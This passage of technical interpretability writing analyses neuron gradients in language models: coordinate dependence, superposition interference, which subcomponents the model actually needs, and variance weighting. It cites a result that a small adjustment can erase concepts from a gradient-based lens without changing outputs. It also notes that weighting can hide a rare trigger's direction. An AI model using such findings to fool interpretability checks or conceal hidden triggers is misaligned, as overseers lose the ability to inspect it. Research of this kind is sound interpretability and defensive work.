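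Their analysis also shows that any cluster count can depend on the choice of coordinates. If we change a layer's coordinates by an invertible matrix M and adjust the later weights to compensate, the model computes the same function, but every gradient v becomes M⁻ᵀv. The rank stays the same, but angles generally change unless M is a rotation, with or without uniform scaling. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If we express the second coordinate in units ten times smaller, they become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98. The rank is still two, but most clustering methods would now find one direction. A rotation works so well between models that the usual coordinates are probably not arbitrary, but this evidence comes from word vectors, not neuron gradients.

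### Which inputs matter in practice

A gradient includes every connection in a neuron's weights, even those that never affect the model's behavior. Some of these connections are probably accidental. Researchers generally believe that language models represent many more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular. A neuron that responds to one feature therefore also responds slightly to others, which is called interference.

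Each overlap has a small effect, but the effects add up. Two random directions in a stream of 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036 in absolute value. Suppose a neuron's weight vector matches one feature exactly, and 200 unrelated features are active with equal strength and random signs. Each adds or subtracts about 0.036, and together they typically shift the reading by about 0.5, half the effect of the intended feature. A trained model can arrange its features to interfere less than this, but the gradient does not show which of the 200 connections serve a purpose.

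Bushnaq and colleagues' method is one way to find out, because it distinguishes how strongly a subcomponent responds from whether the model needs it. On average, the model needs only 205 of its 9,972 subcomponents at a given token. One subcomponent in an attention layer responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but the model usually needs it only when a word like "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. Otherwise, there is no earlier word for the subcomponent to match, and its response has little effect. A large dot product with a read vector therefore doesn't by itself show that the reading matters.

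Real inputs may also vary little along a direction that a neuron reads. Suppose a neuron has weight 1 on a direction where the input's standard deviation is 0.01, and weight 0.1 on a perpendicular direction where it is 1. The gradient is ten times larger along the first direction, but the second causes ten times as much variation in the neuron's pre-activation. When Bushnaq and colleagues compare what different attention heads read, they account for this by giving more weight to axes along which the data vary more. We could do the same with a neuron's gradients before computing their rank.

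Mackey and colleagues trained a small adjustment to a model that erased chosen concepts from the Jacobian lens without changing the model's outputs. The adjustment changed how the model would respond to activations it doesn't produce. A neuron's gradient with respect to an earlier layer also includes directions that the model's activations don't use, so part of the gradient may describe responses to activations that never occur.

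Restricting gradients to the directions in which real activations vary requires a good estimate of those directions, which is hard to get in a space with many dimensions. In a 16-dimensional test network where the correct directions were known, Mackey and colleagues recovered them accurately by following small changes in the input through the network. Comparing each activation with its nearest neighbors gave much noisier estimates.

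Weighting the gradient by how much the activations vary is a problem for someone looking for a rare trigger. If the trigger is missing from the sample, the activations will not vary along its direction, so the weighting will remove that direction. The unweighted gradient keeps it, along with all the interference.
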